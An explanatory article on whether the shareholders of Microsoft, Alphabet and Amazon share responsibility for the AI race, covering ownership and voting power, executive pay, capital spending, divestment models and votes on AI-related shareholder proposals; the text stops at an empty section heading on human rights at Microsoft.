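# Shareholder responsibility for the AI race at Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon

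## Who owns Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, and what owners can do

Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Amazon are American technology companies that run the world's largest cloud-computing businesses, which rent out computing capacity in data centres. The industry calls companies of this size hyperscalers. All three are also spending heavily on artificial intelligence, partly because their rivals are. Shareholder responsibility for the AI race is the question of whether the owners of these companies share the blame if that rivalry leads the companies to build or release AI in a way that endangers other people.

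A few of the owners are billionaires who founded the companies, but institutions such as index funds and pension funds hold most of the stock. They hold it for millions of savers who never chose the companies' strategy and often do not know that they have a stake in it, which makes shareholders an odd group to accuse. Yet the same institutions elect the directors and collect the gains. How much blame shareholders could bear depends partly on who holds the shares, who casts the votes and what a vote can do.

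### What counts as racing

AI racing here means building or releasing the most capable AI systems faster than a company would if its rivals were not doing the same. Spending alone does not prove racing, since part of any data-centre budget serves ordinary cloud customers, but the sums are large and rising. Microsoft made about $41 billion of capital investments between April and June 2026, mainly in technical infrastructure, and forecast more than $50 billion for July to September, according to Expansión's *Microsoft ofrece retiros a 60,000 trabajadores tras acumular miles de despidos* (2026). Alphabet spent $91.4 billion in the whole of 2025, roughly the same as those two Microsoft quarters combined and 74% more than it spent in 2024, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), a data vendor's analysis of company filings. In the proxy statement of Amazon (2026), the document that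 a company sends to shareholders before its annual meeting, investors behind a climate proposal cited a plan by Amazon to spend almost $150 billion on data centres over 15 years. That figure comes from a March 2024 press report, so it is better read as a minimum than as a current estimate.

Better evidence of racing comes from employees of AI companies. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing AI development. They said that each company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration that may come once AI systems automate AI research. The first 20 signatories listed include the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind (Alphabet's AI laboratory) and a Google vice-president for AI safety, but nobody from Microsoft or Amazon. The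 statement is therefore more direct evidence about Alphabet than about the other two, although both sell computing power to laboratories whose staff signed.

### From saver to company

Two institutions usually stand between a saver and Microsoft. When a shop worker pays into a pension, the pension fund is an asset owner, which holds money on behalf of others. Insurers, endowments and sovereign funds are also asset owners, holding money for their beneficiaries or for a state. The pension fund can buy shares itself or give the money to an asset manager, a firm such as BlackRock that invests other people's money for a fee. The manager often puts the money into an index fund, which holds every company on a list in set proportions, so the manager cannot sell a company's shares over objections to its strategy.

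Savers have tiny stakes in these companies, even when a pension fund pools their money. The Retail Employees Superannuation Trust, an Australian pension fund, held 46,254 Microsoft shares worth $23.7 million, its fifth-largest reported holding, according to MarketBeat's *Retail Employees Superannuation Pty Ltd as trustee for Retail Employees Superannuation Trust*. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), the company's annual report to its regulator, lists 7.43 billion shares, so the fund had about six votes in a million.

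Savers almost never cast those votes. People who buy shares through their own brokerage account can vote, but many don't, and a US broker may then vote for them only on routine business, such as approving the auditor. At Alphabet's 2026 meeting, 580 million votes went unused on every non-routine item for this reason. A pension fund or sovereign fund votes the shares it holds directly. If it hires a manager to run a separate account, their contract specifies who votes. If it buys into a pooled fund, such as most index funds, the manager normally votes.

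US filings show that the investor with the power to sell a share does not always have the power to vote it. At the end of 2023 BlackRock could sell all 630 million of its Amazon shares but vote only 566 million of them, which suggests that clients had kept about a tenth of the votes. Vanguard, the other giant of index investing, reported sole power to sell 732 million Amazon shares and sole power to vote none, because its funds are separate legal entities that formally hold the votes, though Vanguard's staff do the voting. A saver in a fund bears the gains and losses on its shares but can neither vote nor sell them. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, has 68 million shares that he can vote but not sell.

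### The largest holders

BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the largest managers of index funds, are known as the Big Three. They are among the largest shareholders in Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon. The table below uses the ownership lists in the proxy statements of Amazon and Alphabet (2026). Alphabet's list leaves out its non-voting stock, so the company's figures in the shares column come from the data aggregator Simply Wall St. The figure for Vanguard's stake in Microsoft comes from MarketBeat (2026), which took it from a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. State Street's percentages for Microsoft and Amazon were calculated, Amazon's from dollar values in Star-Telegram's *Who owns Amazon?* (2026).

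| Company | Holder | % of shares | % of votes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Vanguard | 9.7 | 9.7 | MarketBeat, end of 2025 |
| Microsoft | State Street | 4.3 | 4.3 | MarketBeat, mid-2026 |
| Microsoft | All insiders | 0.03 | 0.03 | MarketBeat, late 2026 |
| Alphabet | Larry Page | at least 3.2 | 27.4 | Simply Wall St; votes from Alphabet, April 2026 |
| Alphabet | Sergey Brin | 5.9 | 25.3 | Simply Wall St; votes from Alphabet, April 2026 |
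| Alphabet | Vanguard | 7.9 | about 3.5 | Simply Wall St; votes from Alphabet, using a 2024 filing |
| Alphabet | BlackRock | 6.7 | 2.5 | Simply Wall St; votes from Alphabet, using a 2024 filing |
| Amazon | Jeff Bezos | 8.8 | 8.8 | Amazon, February 2026 |
| Amazon | Vanguard | 7.2 | 7.2 | Amazon, using a 2024 filing |
| Amazon | BlackRock | 5.9 | 5.9 | Amazon, using a 2024 filing |
| Amazon | State Street | 3.6 | 3.6 | Star-Telegram, May 2026 |

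The Microsoft rows leave out at least one of the company's largest shareholders, BlackRock. Page's 3.2% counts only his ten-vote shares, so his total stake may be larger. Some of the older figures have since changed, and a more recent count by Simply Wall St puts BlackRock's stake in Amazon at 6.9%. Vanguard's reported stake in Microsoft rose from 8.6% at the end of 2022 to just under 9% a year later, according to SecForm4's *The Vanguard Group 13D and 13G filings for Microsoft Corporation*, before it reached 9.7%.

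Vanguard's holdings have become harder to track. US companies must list every known holder of more than 5% of a class of voting stock. In March 2026, Vanguard told the SEC that, after an internal reorganisation, the parent firm no longer counts as the owner of shares held by its subsidiaries, which will report separately. Alphabet now mentions Vanguard only in a footnote and does not know whether any single Vanguard subsidiary is above the 5% threshold.

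Sovereign funds hold smaller stakes. Norges Bank, which runs Norway's oil fund, had a Microsoft stake worth about $50 billion, or roughly 1.4% of the company. Institutions of all kinds hold 71% of Microsoft, 68% of Amazon and 65% of Alphabet.

### Alphabet's founders and their ten-vote shares

Alphabet has a dual-class structure, in which some shares carry more votes than others, so investors can own most of its stock without controlling the company. Despite the term, Alphabet has three classes of shares. Class A shares carry one vote each, Class C shares carry none, and both trade on the stock exchange. Class B shares carry ten votes each, do not trade, and belong almost entirely to insiders. In April 2026 there were 5.82 billion Class A, 836 million Class B and 5.46 billion Class C shares. Class B made up 6.9% of the stock but held 58.9% of the voting power, with 8.36 billion of 14.18 billion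 votes.

Google's founders, Page and Brin, own about 748 million Class B shares. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) puts their combined voting power at the June meeting at 52.9%; Alphabet's own table, from two months earlier, gives 52.7%. On either figure, they can outvote all other shareholders combined. With the present number of shares, a majority takes about 709 million Class B shares, less than 6% of all Alphabet stock. Alphabet pays its staff in Class C shares, so new awards reduce the founders' economic stake but not their control. Proposals for one vote per share fail because the founders can vote them down, even though Glass Lewis found that most independent shareholders were in favour.

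At Microsoft and Amazon, each share has one vote. Bezos is still Amazon's executive chair and largest individual holder, but Vanguard and BlackRock together have more votes than he does. Microsoft has no controlling founder, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, owns less than 0.01% of the company. A large enough group of institutions could replace the board of either company. At Alphabet, outside shareholders (everyone except founders and other insiders) can only make their dissent visible, so they have a much stronger excuse, at least initially, than Microsoft's shareholders for saying they had no power to change anything.

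### What a shareholder can do

Under US corporate law, the board runs the company. Shareholders do not vote on Microsoft's data-centre budget or on when Google releases a model. Their influence is mostly indirect, and much of it is not binding.

Shareholders' strongest power is electing directors. A Microsoft director needs a majority of the votes cast (Microsoft, 2025). Amazon also applies a majority standard and holds elections every year. Its shareholders can call a special meeting to nominate candidates, and qualifying shareholders can put their own candidates on the company's ballot, a right called proxy access. Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* require a majority of the voting power present at the meeting. A director who falls short must offer to resign, but a board committee reviews the offer, so the director may remain on the board.

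Investors sometimes use a board election to punish a particular decision. Before Amazon's May 2026 meeting, a group of investors circulated an appeal about the director Patricia Stonesifer, whose committee they held responsible for leaving shareholder proposals off the ballot. The Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), an international network of investors, provides the text in *Amazon Vote on Directors (Patricia Stonesifer)* (2026).

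Shareholders have two kinds of vote on pay. The vote on executive pay is advisory, so the board may ignore the result. Alphabet holds this vote only every three years, and the next is due in 2029. A vote on a plan to pay staff in stock has more force, because stock-exchange rules generally require shareholders to approve such a plan. In 2026, Alphabet had to ask shareholders for permission to add 200 million Class C shares to its plan. Shareholders could therefore, in principle, refuse the stock that rewards a strategy, even though they have no power to forbid the strategy.

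A shareholder proposal is a shareholder's request, put to a vote at the annual meeting, and it too is usually advisory. A shareholder needs little capital to file one. AktienCheck's *Microsoft Aktie* (2026) reports that four are on the ballot for Microsoft's meeting on 8 December 2026 and that the board opposes them all. One asks the company to report on whether its checks stop customers from using its AI and cloud services to abuse human rights. A Catholic religious order filed it with 55 other shareholders, who together hold a little over $300 million of stock, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). That is roughly 0.01% of Microsoft.

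Getting a proposal onto the ballot is the harder part. In 2026, Amazon left out seven proposals and proponents withdrew two more, so shareholders voted on four. It may become harder still. *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (Holloway, 2026) reports that the SEC is moving to end federal oversight of such proposals, although Microsoft has agreed to preserve them through 2027.

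Large investors also talk to companies in private, which the industry calls engagement. Amazon met holders of more than 22% of its shares before the 2026 meeting, including 66 of its 100 largest unaffiliated shareholders, according to Quartr's *Amazon (AMZN) Proxy filing summary* (2026). Big owners therefore get a hearing, but these figures don't show what they asked for. Nothing said in these private talks binds the board, so investors' influence comes from the votes they might cast later if they are unsatisfied.

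Owners who have given up on persuading a company can sell their shares, unless they are index funds. But a sale passes the shares and their votes to another investor without taking money out of the company. In 2025, Alphabet's operations generated $164.7 billion in cash, well above its capital spending, and it spent $45.7 billion buying back shares, so it was not relying on shareholders for new money to build data centres. Selling could influence a company only through its share price, which also sets the value of executives' stock awards.

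Shareholders can also sue, either on the company's behalf against directors who breached their duties or for their own losses if the company misled the market. A judgment is binding. What shareholders must prove against directors depends largely on where the company is incorporated (Washington for Microsoft, Delaware for Alphabet). Courts in both states are reluctant to second-guess business decisions that directors made in good faith and with reasonable care, so a suit that merely called the AI strategy reckless would probably fail.

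## How share prices and pay reward AI spending

Shareholders don't vote on the AI budget, but their trading sets the company's share price. The company receives nothing when one investor buys a share from another, but its managers still care about the price because it determines the value of their own stock, affects how cheaply the company can hire and shapes how the public judges the chief executive. At other companies, a low price also invites a takeover. That is unlikely at Microsoft, whose outside shareholders held $3.6 trillion of stock at the end of 2025, according to its annual report, and Page and Brin could refuse any offer for Alphabet. The share price therefore influences these managers mostly through their pay.

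### How executive pay follows the share price

Satya Nadella's pay for the year to June 2026 was $90.6 million, about 6% less than a year earlier, as Constantin reported in *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* (2026). This included $77.5 million in stock awards and a $10.3 million cash bonus, according to Rediff's *How Much Is Satya Nadella Paid?*. Falling Xbox revenue reduced the bonus, while Microsoft's other businesses met or beat their targets, according to Multiplayer.it's *Il calo di Xbox frena il compenso di Satya Nadella*. For several years, Microsoft has also tied part of its executives' stock to cloud revenue. This indirectly rewards AI sales, because customers rent computing power for AI through the cloud business.

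Alphabet ties executive pay to its share price more directly. Executives receive some stock for staying at the company and some whose quantity depends on total shareholder return, meaning share-price gains plus dividends. According to Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), the company ranks its three-year return against those of the other companies in the S&P 100, an index of large American companies. Executives receive none of these return-based shares if Alphabet ranks low, and double the target number if it ranks high.

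Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, received a new three-year award on these lines in March 2026. It has a target value of about $385 million:

- $84 million in stock that depends only on his staying;
- $126 million in stock that depends on Alphabet's rank;
- $130 million in units of Waymo, the self-driving car company;
- $45 million in units of Wing, the drone delivery company.

The Waymo and Wing units pay out only if those businesses gain value. Pichai's pay package could reach $692 million, according to The Next Web's *Alphabet handed Sundar Pichai a $692M pay package*. That total includes three years' salary and assumes every performance element pays double. Waymo depends on AI, so the award includes an AI goal of a kind, but none of the measures in the proxy statement concerns Google's AI models, its data centres or the safety of either.

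Basing Pichai's pay on Alphabet's rank among other companies gives him little direct incentive to race Microsoft and Amazon, because they are only two of about a hundred companies in the ranking. If the 55th percentile earns him his target and the 75th earns double, each place Alphabet gains in between is worth about $6 million to him, whichever company it passes. For a dangerous race, it matters more that a disaster that hit all hundred companies equally would leave Alphabet's rank unchanged. Pichai would then receive the same number of shares, although each would be worth less.

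Amazon gives its executives stock that they collect over five years or more, with no performance goals attached. The board's pay committee sets the size of each grant by assuming that the share price will rise by a fixed percentage every year, so executives earn less than intended if the price stays flat. Amazon's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders & Proxy Statement* (2026) argues that fixed targets would distract executives when the company has to change course quickly, and gives the recent surge in demand for AI as an example. Andy Jassy, the chief executive, collected 201,000 shares in 2025, 11% fewer than in 2023, but his realised pay rose from $29.2 million to $45.3 million because the share price had risen.

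Under these plans, executives' pay depends on what investors believe about AI. If investors came to think that the data centres would never earn back their cost, the same stock awards would give executives a reason to build fewer of them. The plans do not separately adjust pay for harm to outsiders, so an executive loses money over such harm only if investors expect the company to pay for it. Founders have the same incentives without stock awards because of the shares they already own. Page and Brin take a salary of $1 and Bezos has never received stock as pay, but all three hold enormous stakes.

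### Votes on pay and directors

Shareholders approved all of these arrangements, by very different margins. The table uses the results published by Microsoft and the analysis in *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*. Amazon's pay figure comes from its 2026 proxy statement, and Jassy's percentage is calculated from the vote counts in Amazon (2025).

| Meeting | Executive pay | Stock plan | Chief executive as director |
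|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2025 | 91.94% | 97.07% | 93.46% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | 80.75% | 90.31% | 98.79% |
| Alphabet, June 2026, estimate without Class B | 40.7% | 70.1% | 96.3% |
| Amazon, May 2025 | 78% | no vote | 99.0% |

Amazon's shareholders approved its pay plan again in May 2026, and every director won a majority, including Patricia Stonesifer, despite the campaign against her, according to Barchart. NBIM, Norges Bank's investment arm, voted for the pay plan and all eleven directors.

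Alphabet does not publish results by share class, so the estimate in the third row assumes that all holders of the ten-vote Class B shares voted with management, and subtracts their votes. If some of them did not vote or voted against, support among the remaining shareholders was higher, so 40.7% is a minimum. Even so, it is likely that most outside votes went against Alphabet's pay and that it passed because of the founders' votes.

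Those investors probably weren't objecting to AI. About 96% of the same votes went to keeping Pichai on the board, which would be unlikely if many of them opposed his strategy. Pay votes usually depend on the size of the awards and on how much of them executives receive merely for staying. Amazon's directors heard similar concerns in private, where most of the discussion about pay concerned its link to performance.

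A vote for a pay plan therefore suggests that an investor accepts executives growing rich when the share price rises, whatever the cause. It is poor evidence that the investor wants an AI race. The pay vote is also a weak way to change strategy because it is advisory. Shareholders could influence strategy much more through the vote on directors at Microsoft or Amazon, but support above 90% for their chief executives gives neither board a reason to worry.

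### Stock pay for staff

Executives receive only a small share of the stock that these companies grant. At Amazon, the most senior executives received 0.22% of all the restricted stock granted to employees between 2023 and 2025. Stock pay cost Alphabet $24.95 billion in 2025, and the company's median employee earned $310,826.

A high share price lets a company hire more cheaply. Alphabet converts the dollar value of its executives' awards into shares at a recent average price, which was $186.13 in February 2025 and $297.98 in March 2026. A $1 million award took about 5,370 shares at the first price and 3,360 at the second, so existing owners gave up 37% less of the company for the same pay. When the price falls, employees' unvested stock loses value, rivals can lure them away more easily, and the company has to give them more shares or cash to keep them.

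This gives the companies a strong reason to care about their share price even when they don't need to sell stock to investors. It matters particularly in AI, where a few laboratories compete for the same researchers. A company that slowed down alone could lose some of them because its shares fell or because they wanted to work on the most advanced models.

Shareholders help to sustain the arrangement by approving the stock plans and accepting buybacks that offset the new shares. But refusing Alphabet's request for 200 million extra shares in 2026 would have had little immediate effect, because 534 million were still available under the plan.

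### The cost of capital

In textbooks, a high share price encourages investment because the company can raise the same amount by selling fewer new shares. That hardly applies to Alphabet, whose capital spending took up only about 55% of the cash from its operations in 2025. Its buybacks fell by 27% as the spending absorbed more cash. Investors received less in the short run and let management keep more for data centres.

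Amazon has less cash to spare. Its operations produced $140 billion in 2025, and it put $128.3 billion, or about 92%, into capital spending. Free cash flow, the money left after that spending, fell from $38 billion to $11 billion. When a shareholder asked about a dividend at the 2026 meeting, Jassy replied that investing in early-stage opportunities, including AI, was the best long-term use of the cash.

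Both companies have also begun to borrow more. Amazon sold $15 billion of bonds in November 2025, and Alphabet sold $20 billion of dollar bonds in February 2026, along with a 100-year sterling bond. Buyers of new bonds have a more direct role than buyers of existing shares, because their money goes to the company. Pension funds and insurers often hold both, so an institution worried about the race would withhold more funding by declining a new bond than by selling old shares. The company could usually still find other lenders or cut its buybacks. The cost of capital constrains Alphabet weakly and Amazon somewhat more, and it will become a stronger constraint on any company whose spending outgrows its cash.

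### Whether investors reward racing

The best-known case of investors reacting to AI competition is from February 2023, a little over two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google announced a rival chatbot, Bard, on 6 February. The next day, Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. On 8 February, Reuters reported that a Google advertisement showed Bard wrongly crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken years before. Google's event in Paris that day gave investors few new details. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 8%, and the company lost about $100 billion in market value.

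Many people thought investors were punishing Google for falling behind. But investors might equally have been punishing it for haste, since the error was in a product it had announced in a hurry. The recovery fits the first explanation better. By mid-May, after Google had presented a long list of AI products at its annual developer conference, the shares were above their price before the fall. Still, the fall did not start Google's scramble. More than a month earlier, in December 2022, The New York Times had reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT.

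The table compares what each company told investors about its capital spending with how its shares moved on the next trading day. It covers five rounds of results, with share moves rounded to whole percentages.

| Results | Microsoft | Alphabet | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Two more quarters near $22.6bn: −6% | About $75bn in 2025: −7% | About $100bn in 2025: −4% |
| Spring 2025 | Slower growth in the next financial year: +8% | About $75bn, unchanged: +2% | No change: 0% |
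| Summer 2025 | Over $30bn next quarter: +4% | About $85bn: +1% | About $31bn a quarter: −8% |
| Autumn 2025 | Faster growth in the financial year: −3% | $91–93bn: +3% | About $125bn: +10% |
| Early 2026 | Less next quarter, after $37.5bn: −10% | $175–185bn in 2026: −1% | About $200bn in 2026: −6% |

Share prices have not consistently rewarded AI spending. Early in both 2025 and 2026, Alphabet and Amazon each forecast spending far above the previous year's, and their shares fell all four times. When they raised their plans later in 2025, their shares rose three times out of four. Microsoft's shares rose when it said spending would grow more slowly and fell when it said spending would grow faster. But the largest fall of all came when it forecast lower spending for the next quarter, so the pattern isn't clear evidence that investors were restraining spending.

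This comparison is hard to interpret because companies announce spending plans together with their profits and sales. When Amazon's shares fell 8% in summer 2025, investors had also learned that its cloud business was growing less than half as fast as Microsoft's Azure. Three months later, Amazon's cloud growth had picked up and its shares rose 10%, even though it planned to spend more. In January 2026, Microsoft's investors learned that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion in contracted future business, and that Azure's growth had slowed slightly. Any of this news could have moved share prices more than the spending plans did.

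Strong demand also causes high spending, so the two often occur together. When Microsoft reported 48% growth at Azure for July to September 2026, its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that customers wanted more than the company could supply, according to Mint's *Microsoft posts blockbuster quarterly results riding on AI boom*. An investor who bought on that news might have been rewarding the sales, the construction or both. And even a large spending plan should not move the share price if investors already expected it.

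An event study tries to isolate the effect of an announcement on a company's share price. The researcher estimates how much the share would have moved with the market that day, subtracts this from the actual move, and compares the remainder with how far the announcement differed from expectations. McConnell and Muscarella used this method in *Corporate Capital Expenditure Decisions and the Market Value of the Firm* (1985) and found that American industrial companies' shares tended to rise when the companies unexpectedly increased their investment plans and to fall when they cut them. In *Capital Investments and Stock Returns* (2004), Titman, Wei and Xie found that companies that raised investment sharply later had lower returns than comparable companies. The effect was stronger in companies with plenty of cash and little debt, whose managers can most easily overspend. The hyperscalers fit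 that description well, but both studies predate the AI boom, and neither separates ordinary investment from investment made to keep up with a rival.

The evidence from longer periods is also mixed. Alphabet's average share price rose by 60% between February 2025 and March 2026, while the company sharply increased its spending. Microsoft also greatly increased its spending, but its shares gained only 3% in the year to October 2026, while the S&P 500 index of large American companies gained 15%. Investors seem to reward AI spending when they can see sales growing with it. Some have asked companies to disclose their returns on AI, which is a demand for profitable spending and has little to do with safety.

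### Active investors, index funds and the flow of savings

Active investors, who choose which shares to buy, make most of these judgements. If they conclude that Microsoft is spending too much, they sell until the price is low enough to attract someone who disagrees. An index fund follows the index instead of judging the spending. If Microsoft makes up 6% of the index, the fund puts $6 of every new $100 into Microsoft. If active investors then drive up the price, Microsoft's weight rises and a little more of the next $100 goes into Microsoft. An index fund that receives no new money does not need to trade when prices change.

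Index funds may influence share prices through their buying. In *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (2021), Gabaix and Koijen estimated that moving $1 from bonds into the stock market raises the market's total value by about $5. This challenged older theory, which held that other investors who know what a share is worth will sell to the fund as soon as it pushes the price too high.

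Many large holders follow rules that keep a fairly fixed share of their money in stocks, so few want to sell when a new buyer arrives, and prices have to rise a long way before enough of them do. The multiple of five comes from an estimate that a 1% rise in the price of the whole market reduces demand for stocks by only about 0.2% (1 divided by 0.2 is 5). To separate cause from effect, the study used trades by particular groups of investors that common influences, such as economic growth, did not explain. Other economists dispute how well this method works and how long the effect on prices lasts.

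The multiple of five applies to the whole market and should not be used for Microsoft alone, because investors swap one company's shares for another's much more readily than they swap stocks for bonds. A saver who moves from an active fund to an index fund adds no new money to stocks, but the switch may still favour the largest companies. In *Passive Investing and the Rise of Mega-Firms* (2020), Jiang, Vayanos and Zheng found that money flowing into index funds raises the share prices of the largest companies disproportionately. Active investors do less to push those prices back down because betting against a very large company is risky.

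Monthly pension contributions from people with no view on AI may therefore make it cheaper for Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon to pay their engineers in stock. This support is largely unaffected by the companies' strategies. It would continue if all three slowed down, and would shrink for one of them only as active investors pushed down its share price and so reduced its weight in the index.

### What selling the shares does

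An active investor who objects to the race can sell their shares. The sale takes no cash from the company, so it affects the company only if the buyers insist on a lower price. A lower price raises the return the shares must offer, and so the company's cost of capital.

Berk and van Binsbergen estimated the size of this effect in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021). Their estimate depends on how much of the market's wealth belongs to investors who refuse to hold the shares, how large the shunned companies are, and how closely their shares move with the rest of the market. They estimated that the socially motivated money invested at the time changed the cost of capital by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. To raise it by one percentage point, investors with more than 80% of all investable wealth would have to refuse to hold the shares. They also detected no change in companies'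 cost of capital when the companies entered or left an index of socially responsible companies.

A standard model of investors who balance risk against return shows why the effect is small. The rise in the required return is

A × w × s/(1 − s) × σ²(1 − ρ²)

where A measures how much investors dislike risk, w is the shunned companies' share of the market, and s is the share of wealth that refuses to hold them. The last part is the risk that the remaining investors cannot offset with other shares: σ is the volatility of the shunned shares and ρ their correlation with the rest of the market. If other shares are close substitutes, ρ is near 1 and the whole expression is near zero.

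The three hyperscalers are a much larger part of the market than tobacco or weapons companies, so a boycott of them should have more effect than usual. Suppose they make up 15% of the market and investors with 10% of all wealth sell their shares. If investors' risk aversion (A) is 3, the shares' volatility (σ) is 30% and their correlation with the rest of the market (ρ) is 0.8, the required return rises by about 0.16 percentage points. On $100 billion of data centres that is $160 million a year, which is unlikely to change a decision to build them. If investors with half of all wealth sold, the rise would be about 1.5 points, which is enough to matter. But these estimates depend on the companies raising their money at the price investors set, and they finance most of their spending from their own cash. A boycott might hurt them more by reducing the value of employees' stock.

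Voting looks better in *Exit versus Voice* (2022), in which Broccardo, Hart and Zingales compare it with selling shares. In their model, a company can avoid causing harm at some cost to its owners, and some investors care at least a little about other people. Suppose that a change of policy would cost a company $1 billion and spare the public $2 billion of harm. A shareholder who owns a millionth of the company would lose $1,000, while everyone else together would gain about $1 billion, so a shareholder with even a very slight concern for others would vote for the change. If responsible investors sell instead, investors who care only about money buy the shares once they are cheap, which undoes much of the pressure on the company. *Exit versus Voice* concludes that voting brings about the best outcome if most investors are socially responsible. If most are purely selfish, selling works better,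 though neither generally achieves the best outcome.

The result depends on votes that bind the company and on voters who act on their own concern for others. Shareholder proposals at Microsoft and Amazon are usually advisory, fund managers cast many of the votes on behalf of savers, and Alphabet's founders hold a majority of the votes there. The result also depends on shareholders knowing which policy prevents the harm. A company that slows down alone may prevent very little if its customers and researchers move to a faster rival. A vote at one company achieves much more when the same investors can cast a similar vote at the others, as the largest index managers can.

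## What shareholder proposals on AI have asked, and how the votes went

The same large investors hold shares in Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, and they have been able to vote on similar AI proposals at all three. None of these proposals has passed. Most ask the company for a report, for example on the data used to train its models or the electricity its data centres use.

Alphabet, Amazon and Meta (the owner of Facebook) put at least ten AI proposals to a vote in 2026, more than in any earlier year, according to Glass Lewis, a firm that advises institutions on how to vote. Older proposals dealt mostly with online platforms. In 2023, for instance, 17.9% of votes at Alphabet supported a report on whether YouTube's policies were in line with legislation, based on counts in Alphabet's *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023). By 2024, shareholders were voting on deepfakes (realistic fake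 images, audio or video) and discrimination by AI systems. Proposals about AI's energy and water use became more common from 2025.

### The main proposals and their results

The results below come from Microsoft, from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* and, for Amazon, from Glass Lewis.

| Subject | Request | Company and year | Proponent | Board's reply | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Outside assessment of ways to limit false AI-generated information | Alphabet, 2026 | Vancity Investment Management | AI principles already reduce the risk | 9.3% |
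| Training data | Report on improper use of outside data | Alphabet, 2026 | National Legal and Policy Center | Existing oversight is comprehensive | 12.2% |
| Training data | Almost the same request | Microsoft, 2025 | National Legal and Policy Center | Opposed | 13.4% |
| Human rights | Report on whether checks stop customers from misusing AI and cloud services | Microsoft, 2025 | About 60 investors | Opposed | 26.3% |
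| Surveillance | Report on data centres in countries with poor human rights records | Microsoft, 2025 | An individual shareholder | Opposed | 27.5% |
| Privacy | Report on gaps in the handling of users' and cloud customers' data | Alphabet, 2026 | Zevin Asset Management | Existing privacy rules and disclosure are enough | 6.0% |
| Climate | Report on meeting climate goals as AI uses more energy | Amazon, 2026 | As You Sow | Existing disclosure is enough | 18.4% |
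| Climate | Almost the same request | Alphabet, 2026 | Trillium | Existing disclosure is enough | 7.3% |
| Water | Report on water use in AI development | Alphabet, 2026 | Inspire Investing | Existing disclosure is enough | 1.5% |
| Board oversight | Give the audit committee formal oversight of AI | Alphabet, 2026 | SHARE, for a church pension plan | Board has the expertise and a new risk committee | 3.7% |
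| Workers | Set up a workers' council on AI and automation | Amazon, 2026 | A warehouse worker | Opposed | 0.001% |

Microsoft ignores abstentions when it calculates the percentage of votes in favor of a proposal, while Alphabet counts them as votes against. Glass Lewis also appears to ignore abstentions, which is why it gives 12.3% instead of 12.2% for the training-data proposal at Alphabet.

The table leaves out some proposals that had little to do with the dangers of AI or won few votes. At Microsoft in 2025, 8.8% of votes supported a report on AI tools for oil and gas companies, and 0.7% supported one on the risk of censorship by generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). Amazon's shareholders rejected eight proposals the same year. One called for stronger board oversight of AI's effects on human rights and another for a report on AI training data, according to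 Quartr's *Amazon (AMZN) AGM 2025 summary* (2025).

Religious investors, labour groups and funds with social aims filed six of the ten shareholder proposals at Alphabet's 2026 meeting, and conservative groups filed the other four. The proponent's politics does not seem to determine the result. A training-data proposal from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, won more votes than any other AI proposal at the meeting. Two other conservative proposals, on viewpoint diversity and content moderation, each won about 0.2% of the vote.

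### Training data

The training-data proposal asks the company to report on the risks of using outside data unethically or improperly to develop AI. The report would cover risks to the company's business and to "public welfare", and explain what the company does about them and how it measures success. The Microsoft version, reproduced in PRI's *Report on AI Data Usage Oversight at Microsoft Corporation*, names three kinds of data that developers might take: personal information from the internet, copyrighted works and confidential business information that users enter.

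Much of its case against Microsoft concerns OpenAI, whose models Microsoft uses. It cites claims that OpenAI collected private conversations and medical data without permission, as well as The New York Times's copyright lawsuit against both companies. It also criticises Recall, a Windows feature that takes searchable screenshots of users' activity. Microsoft delayed Recall after objections but later released it.

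The proposal describes Microsoft as an early leader in the "AI arms race" and treats that as an advantage worth protecting. It argues that careful use of data could reduce the risk of regulation and attract customers. Strict limits on data might slow the development of new models, but the proposal is meant to help Microsoft compete.

### How many outside shareholders supported it

At Alphabet, the 12% result understates support among outside shareholders because the founders hold a majority of the votes. If the founders held 52.9% of all votes and opposed the proposal, and turnout was 91.3%, they cast about 58% of the votes present (52.9 ÷ 91.3) and outside shareholders cast the other 42%. Support from 12.3% of the votes present would then be about 29% of the outside votes (12.3 ÷ 42).

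This slightly understates support because turnout includes shares that brokers brought to the meeting but could not vote on this proposal. The counts in *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* allow a better estimate:

- Shareholders could have cast 14,181 million votes, and 12,951 million of these were present at the meeting.
- Brokers could not use 580 million of the votes present, which left 12,370 million, including abstentions.
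- The founders had 52.7% of all possible votes, or 7,474 million. Subtracting these leaves 4,897 million.
- The proposal received 1,511 million votes, or 31% of the remainder.

Excluding the other directors and executives as well raises the figure to 32%. If every holder of the ten-vote Class B shares, including those outside management, opposed the proposal, support among the remaining votes was almost 38%. These estimates assume that the excluded shareholders voted against the proposal. If some didn't vote, outside shareholders cast a larger share of the votes, and support among them was lower. Roughly a third is therefore a reasonable estimate of outside support.

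That is more than twice the 13% that an almost identical proposal won at Microsoft. Investors may have been more worried about Google's use of data than Microsoft's. Alphabet's outside shareholders might also support more proposals as a protest against the founders' control, but that would probably have raised support for the climate proposal too. It won about 19% of outside votes at Alphabet, calculated the same way, and 18% at Amazon, which has no controlling founder.

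### Human rights at Microsoft

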